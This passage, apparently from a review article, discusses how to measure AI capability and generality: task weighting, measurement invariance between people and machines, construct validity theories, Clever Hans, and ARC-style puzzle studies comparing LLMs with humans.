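where f(M, t) is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q(t) is the probability of meeting that task. The sum is the performance one should expect on a task drawn at random from Q. It involves no hidden ability and no list of faculties.

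Dhar and colleagues argue against intelligence tests by showing that models with higher scores on ARC's puzzles did not always do better on LMArena, where people choose between two models' answers, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. This is a fair objection to treating one puzzle test as a measure of everything, but a weaker objection to a broad summary of many tests, such as the simple average that Zhu found to be a good predictor.

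Dhar and colleagues do not think an average is enough, because one model may fail only on the hardest tasks while another with the same average fails on trivial ones. They therefore also measure how widely a model's successes spread across levels of difficulty, and treat a narrow spread as a sign of generality. On this measure alone, a weaker model can score as more general than a stronger one. If one model solves every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 4, their formula gives the weaker model 1.22 and the stronger one 0.43, because the stronger model's successes cover a wider range. The measure describes a model's consistency and makes sense only beside a measure of how much the model can do.

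Both measures also depend on Q. Suppose model A succeeds on 90% of programming tasks and 40% of office tasks, while model B succeeds on 60% of each. If programming makes up four-fifths of the tasks, A scores 80% and B scores 60%. If it makes up one-fifth, A scores 50% and B still scores 60%.

Dhar and colleagues ask for a "diverse and representative sample of tasks", but a sample has to represent some larger set. That set could be what employees do at work, what users type into a chatbot, what most adults can do, or every task that anyone could set. These give different results, and people who disagree about intelligence will choose differently. Dhar and colleagues don't say how to weight the tasks. Legg and Hutter, who faced the same problem with their environments, proposed a formula for the weights, though it depended on an arbitrary choice.

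Their mathematical results show that averaging over more tasks gives a more precise estimate of performance, provided that each task is drawn independently from Q. This doesn't fill the gap, because a large sample from the wrong population can also give a very precise result.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds similar hidden choices in other definitions. A phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or under what conditions. The paper also tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on performance, but not under definitions based on CHC abilities or on efficient learning.

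The old disagreement therefore returns, but in a form people can sometimes settle. A hospital can count the kinds of letters, summaries and questions its staff deal with in a month and use those proportions as Q. Two people who disagree about the nature of intelligence could both accept the result, because it concerns only that hospital. No similar count exists for "tasks in general", so a claim that one model is more general than another needs either a stated Q or evidence that the ranking holds under many different choices of Q.

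Replacing intelligence with generality also removes a distinction that Gignac and Szodorai tried to preserve. A developer could train a system separately on every kind of task in Q, and the system would get a perfect score. That would suit someone who only has tasks of those kinds, but anyone who wants to know how the system handles a kind of task outside Q would still need to test it on one.

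## How can we tell whether a test measures the same thing in a person and a machine?

In a digit-span test, a person hears a list of digits and repeats it from memory, and a typical adult manages about seven. Suppose a researcher types 50 digits into a program, and the program returns all 50 in the right order. The program has access to the whole list while it answers, so it only has to copy. A person who could see the list would also get all 50 right, but that score would not measure their memory span.

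The same instructions and scoring rule measured memory in the person and copying in the program. The two scores also predict different things. Someone who remembers more digits than most people will probably do better than most at mental arithmetic. The program's score of 50 doesn't predict how well it would do if the list were removed.

### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same construct in the same way in two groups, so that researchers can compare their scores. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain the idea with a standard model of how a test-taker gets a score on one item of a test:

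xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the test-taker's level of the construct, λᵢ is how strongly the score xᵢ depends on ξ, αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is random error. Suppose ξ is memory, measured in standard deviations from the adult average. For people, the digit-span test might have an α of 7 and a λ of 1, so a person one standard deviation above average would repeat about eight digits. For the program with 50 digits in view, α is 50 and λ is 0, because a better or worse memory would not change its score.

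Full invariance requires that

F(x | ξ = y, g) = F(x | ξ = y)

for every level y and every group g, where F is the distribution of scores. In other words, test-takers with the same level of the construct must have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. A weaker condition, metric invariance, requires only that λ is the same in both groups. The averages of the two groups are then still not comparable, since α may differ.

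To check for invariance, researchers give the test to a sample of people and a sample of AI systems, estimate α and λ separately for each group, and see whether the estimates differ by more than chance. If they do, either the test is flawed, or the construct is different in machines or absent from them.

The best-documented failures involve personality questionnaires. These include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet", and the scorer reverses the answer to one statement in each pair. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), Dorner and colleagues found in 2023 that three LLMs tended to agree with both statements. Averaging the scores can hide this. A program that answers 5 out of 5 to everything scores 5 on half the statements and, after reversal, 1 on the other half, so its average is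 3, which is close to the human average on many traits.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 LLMs tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and were sometimes negatively correlated with it. Tests of ability are less prone to this failure, because a model can't get the right answers by agreeing with everything. But a person and a machine can still reach the same correct answer in different ways, as the digit-span example shows.

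### What it would take to show that an LLM reasons

Construct validity is a broader requirement: a test must measure what it is said to measure. Scholars disagree about what that takes. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts and applies them to claims about reasoning in LLMs.

On Denny Borsboom's account, a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The digit-span test is not valid for the program, because memory does not cause its score. To show that an LLM reasons, a researcher would have to find its ability to reason inside the model and show that changes in that ability change the benchmark scores. Interpretability researchers have found mechanisms for narrow operations such as addition, but Freiesleben thinks this falls well short of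 finding one for reasoning. A strict supporter of Borsboom could conclude that nobody should yet say that LLMs reason. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because words like "reason" help people describe and predict what LLMs do.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its relations to other constructs and to things researchers can observe. They called this web a nomological network. In CHC theory, for example, reasoning includes continuing sequences and drawing logical conclusions, and people who reason well tend to have good working memories. Someone who claims that LLMs reason would first have to write down such a network and then build benchmarks for the tasks in it. Two benchmarks for the same task should agree, and their scores should predict success outside the test. Across many models, reasoning scores should correlate with working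 memory scores but not with scores for something unrelated, such as emotional intelligence in Freiesleben's example.

Freiesleben prefers this account because it explains what "reasoning" means without requiring anyone to find it inside the model. With LLMs, though, some of its predictions are too easy to confirm. Models' scores on almost all benchmarks correlate, so a link between reasoning and working memory is weak evidence. Finding that reasoning is unrelated to something would be stronger evidence, but a shared influence such as the developer's budget could make even unrelated abilities correlate. If a prediction fails, the researcher has to decide whether the benchmark or the network is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first.

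Samuel Messick and Michael Kane focused on the conclusions that people draw from test scores. On their account, someone who says that an LLM reasons has to state what that implies, such as that it will solve unfamiliar logic problems or that a law firm can rely on it to check contracts. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. If a program copies 50 digits, that is good evidence that it can copy another 50, but not that it will remember a client's name next week.

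Freiesleben objects that this account does little to explain what reasoning is. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* replies that researchers can check a chain of conclusions without settling what reasoning is. The paper mentions companies that advertised their legal research tools as free of invented content, citing how they had built them. A later evaluation found invented content in the answers to more than 17% of queries.

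Messick and Kane's account is enough for someone choosing a product, but not for comparing reasoning in people and machines. Justified predictions about an LLM don't show that it has what people call reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl's account is more useful for this comparison because researchers can check whether the same relations hold in both groups.

### Clever Hans

Researchers need many test-takers to check for invariance or to study a network of correlations. Psychologists who study animals sometimes have only one animal to test, and it can't explain what it is doing, so they rely on control experiments.

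The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read a clock, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. Observers suspected his trainer of giving him the answers, but Hans could perform when the trainer was absent. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

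In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer, or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. The horse had been tapping until he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression. Questioners did not know they were making these changes, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

Sending the trainer away had ruled out fraud by the trainer, but not help from anyone else. Pfungst's experiment worked because the two remaining explanations, that Hans could do arithmetic and that he was reading faces, predicted different results. If Hans was reading faces, he should have done much worse when the questioner didn't know the answer, but if he could do arithmetic, this should have made no difference.

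### Six principles for testing AI

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell argues that AI researchers should test machines as psychologists test animals and infants. She proposes six principles:

- be aware of your own tendency to see human traits in other things
- doubt every explanation, including your own, and design control experiments to test alternatives
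- vary the questions to see whether the ability holds up
- find out how the system produces its answers
- distinguish performance (what a system does on a test) from competence (the ability the test is meant to measure)
- study the errors, and treat negative results as worth publishing

Mitchell illustrates the first principle with photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all seem to be smiling. The monkey's expression is a sign of terror, and the robot's is the output of a program.

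Research on infants shows how long it can take to work out what a test measures. In a 2007 study, babies watched one puppet try to climb a hill while a second helped it up and a third pushed it down. Almost all of the babies then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer helpful behaviour. In 2012, another team noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill only when it was helped. When they moved the bouncing to the bottom, the babies' preference changed. The original team disputed this in 2015. In 2024, a much larger study by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

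Applying the sixth principle can reveal how a machine works. One study found that GPT-4 made more mistakes when the correct answer was unusual text, even if the task was otherwise equivalent. This pattern would be strange in a person following a general method, but it makes sense in a system trained to predict text.

These principles can expose a bad explanation, but they do not provide a common scale. Pfungst showed that the horse Hans was not doing arithmetic, but his findings could not be used to give Hans a score for it.

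### Right answers and unintended rules

Mitchell's group has applied these ideas to ARC-style puzzles in two papers due to appear in the proceedings of NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine learning conference. In the first, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, each about one simple idea such as "inside and outside". They asked three LLMs to produce the final grid and state the rule. They then judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong, and did the same for rules that people had written in an earlier study.

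| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule, when the grid was correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% |
| People | 73.0% | 91.1% of the rules that the researchers could classify |

Mitchell summarises the last column as about 70% for the models and 90% for people. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, put them in numerical order and take the second. This fitted the examples and happened to give the right answer. The colours had a numerical order because the models received each grid as numbers, with 1 for blue and 2 for red. People saw coloured pictures, so they could not have used that rule.

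The difference between 70% and 90% is less certain than it looks. For about 19% of the correct human answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If these count as failures, the human figure falls to 74%, about the same as the models'. The true figure is likely to be higher, because in some of these cases people probably had the intended rule but expressed it badly. Beger and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would use similar shortcuts if they saw numbers. And a model may not have used its stated rule to find the answer, although the rule and the grid matched in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

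When the models received pictures instead of numbers, their scores understated rather than overstated their ability to find rules. o3 produced the correct grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. Gemini produced the correct grid for 6% and stated the rule for 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find the rule and still give a wrong answer.

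For the second paper, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 400 public ARC puzzles. A model had to use each rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- recognise which examples follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a faulty example
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The models solved 63% to 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

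Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a solver with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. The models also did each test in a fresh conversation, so they had to work out the rule again, whereas a person would normally remember it. There are no human scores for the five tests, so it is unclear how much better people would do.

Another result suggests that much of the problem is inconsistency. Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tests. Giving the model each test once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it a single test five times exposed one in 20.2%. Asking the model to use the rule in different ways therefore revealed some extra weakness, but most of the failures would have appeared from repetition alone.

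Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, examined the internal activity of models with published weights as they worked on 1,600 new puzzles. This activity was similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the rules were quite different. It was less closely related to the concepts the puzzles' designers had in mind. This is evidence that the models form general categories, though not necessarily the ones the designers intended. The models did not apply these categories reliably, since even the best model solved all ten versions of a puzzle less than 24% of the time.

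### Remembering a task and using a record of it

Haznitrama and colleagues faced the digit-span problem when they built NeuroCognition, a benchmark based on three tests that psychologists use with people. In one, the test-taker opens boxes to look for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. A person has to remember what was in each box. The LLMs would have had no information about earlier turns, so the researchers gave them a full record of their moves, which they had to use but did not have to remember.

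The 11 human participants averaged 0.90 out of 1 without the record and 0.98 with it. Several models scored close to zero on the hardest picture version even with the record. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering the state of the task, while LLMs struggle to use it even when they have it.

The conclusion about people fits the scores, although 11 participants are too few to show how adults in general would do. The conclusion about LLMs is less secure. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers supplemented the pictures with text that contained no new information. GPT-5 could evidently keep track of the boxes once it did not have to rely on the picture. The strongest models' remaining errors were mostly ones that losing track would explain, such as reopening an empty box, but misreading a picture could cause those too.

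The benchmark also includes a text version of Raven's matrices, with strings of characters in place of shapes. Haznitrama and colleagues argue that both versions measure fluid reasoning because that ability is, by definition, independent of format. But a definition cannot show that a test measures the ability. Small groups of nine people got about 44% on the text version, while people in an earlier study got 81% on the picture version. Models generally did better on the text version. The text puzzles may be harder for people, or they may depend on a different skill.

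A more useful check is whether people and models find the same versions of a test hard. If the test measures the same ability in both groups, a change that makes it harder for one should usually make it harder for the other. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the order of difficulty correlated with the human order at 0.72 and 0.79, about as well as one person's order usually matched another's. For the other eight models, the correlation was near zero or negative, which is a reason not to compare their scores with people's.

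### Should researchers stop using human tests?

Sühr and colleagues think LLMs need tests of their own. They compare giving an LLM a human test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. Psychologists choose and adjust test questions using the answers of a particular population, so the scores may mean something else outside it. A university entrance exam, for example, would be unsuitable for assessing young children. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to start from how LLMs behave, identify traits that explain the behaviour, and then design and check tests on LLMs. Some of these traits may overlap with human ones, and others may be new.

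*On the Measure of Intelligence* adds that developers can study a human test and program the solutions, as one developer did in the 1960s with a system for solving analogies. Chollet advises borrowing psychologists' methods for designing tests, but not the tests themselves.

Freiesleben would still begin with a human theory. When people hear that a machine is good at reasoning, they expect it to perform like a person who reasons well. If researchers used "reasoning" for whatever trait they found in LLMs, the word's meaning could change without the public noticing. Starting from the human network of relations keeps the word close to its usual meaning, although Freiesleben accepts that the network for LLMs may differ.

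These positions are largely compatible, because one is mainly about test questions and the other is about concepts. Researchers could keep the human concept of reasoning and write new questions for it. Freiesleben agrees that established tests may not work on LLMs, which may have seen the answers in training. But a test designed and checked only on LLMs can't be used to compare them with people until people have taken it too and researchers have checked for invariance again. If the trait turned out to exist only in LLMs, it would need its own name.

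### Failing for an irrelevant reason

A machine can also fail a test of an ability it has. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to a child who fails a question about someone's false belief because she misunderstands the wording. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily explain away an LLM's successes but rarely its failures. They call the unjustified use of human standards anthropocentric bias and describe two forms of it.

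Failing a test does not always show a lack of the ability being tested. Hu and Frank tested whether language models could tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". The models often did worse when asked which sentence was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Answering the question required a model to comment on grammar, which is a different skill from following it.

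Comparisons can also mislead when people and machines are tested under different conditions. In one study, people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

This kind of explanation could excuse any failure, so it needs evidence. Taylor Webb and colleagues used it to answer Lewis and Mitchell's finding that GPT models did badly on letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. They said the puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models could not do well without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the result. But people also have to keep track of positions, and that could reasonably count as part of solving the puzzle. Researchers can test such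 an explanation by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the failure disappears, as Hu and Frank did. Pfungst similarly removed a source of help and found that the success disappeared.

The other form of bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. An LLM that added numbers by an unusual procedure would still be competent at addition if the procedure worked for any numbers. Millière and Rathkopf accept that researchers have to start from human abilities, the only undisputed examples of thinking in language, but they deny that a machine must have the same mechanisms.

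By that standard, Claude's rule about numbered colours is not inferior just because a person would not think of it. Researchers can renumber the colours, which leaves the picture unchanged, and see whether the model still finds the answer. Preliminary experiments by Beger's team on the original ARC puzzles and ARC-AGI-2 suggest that models rely on the standard numbering.
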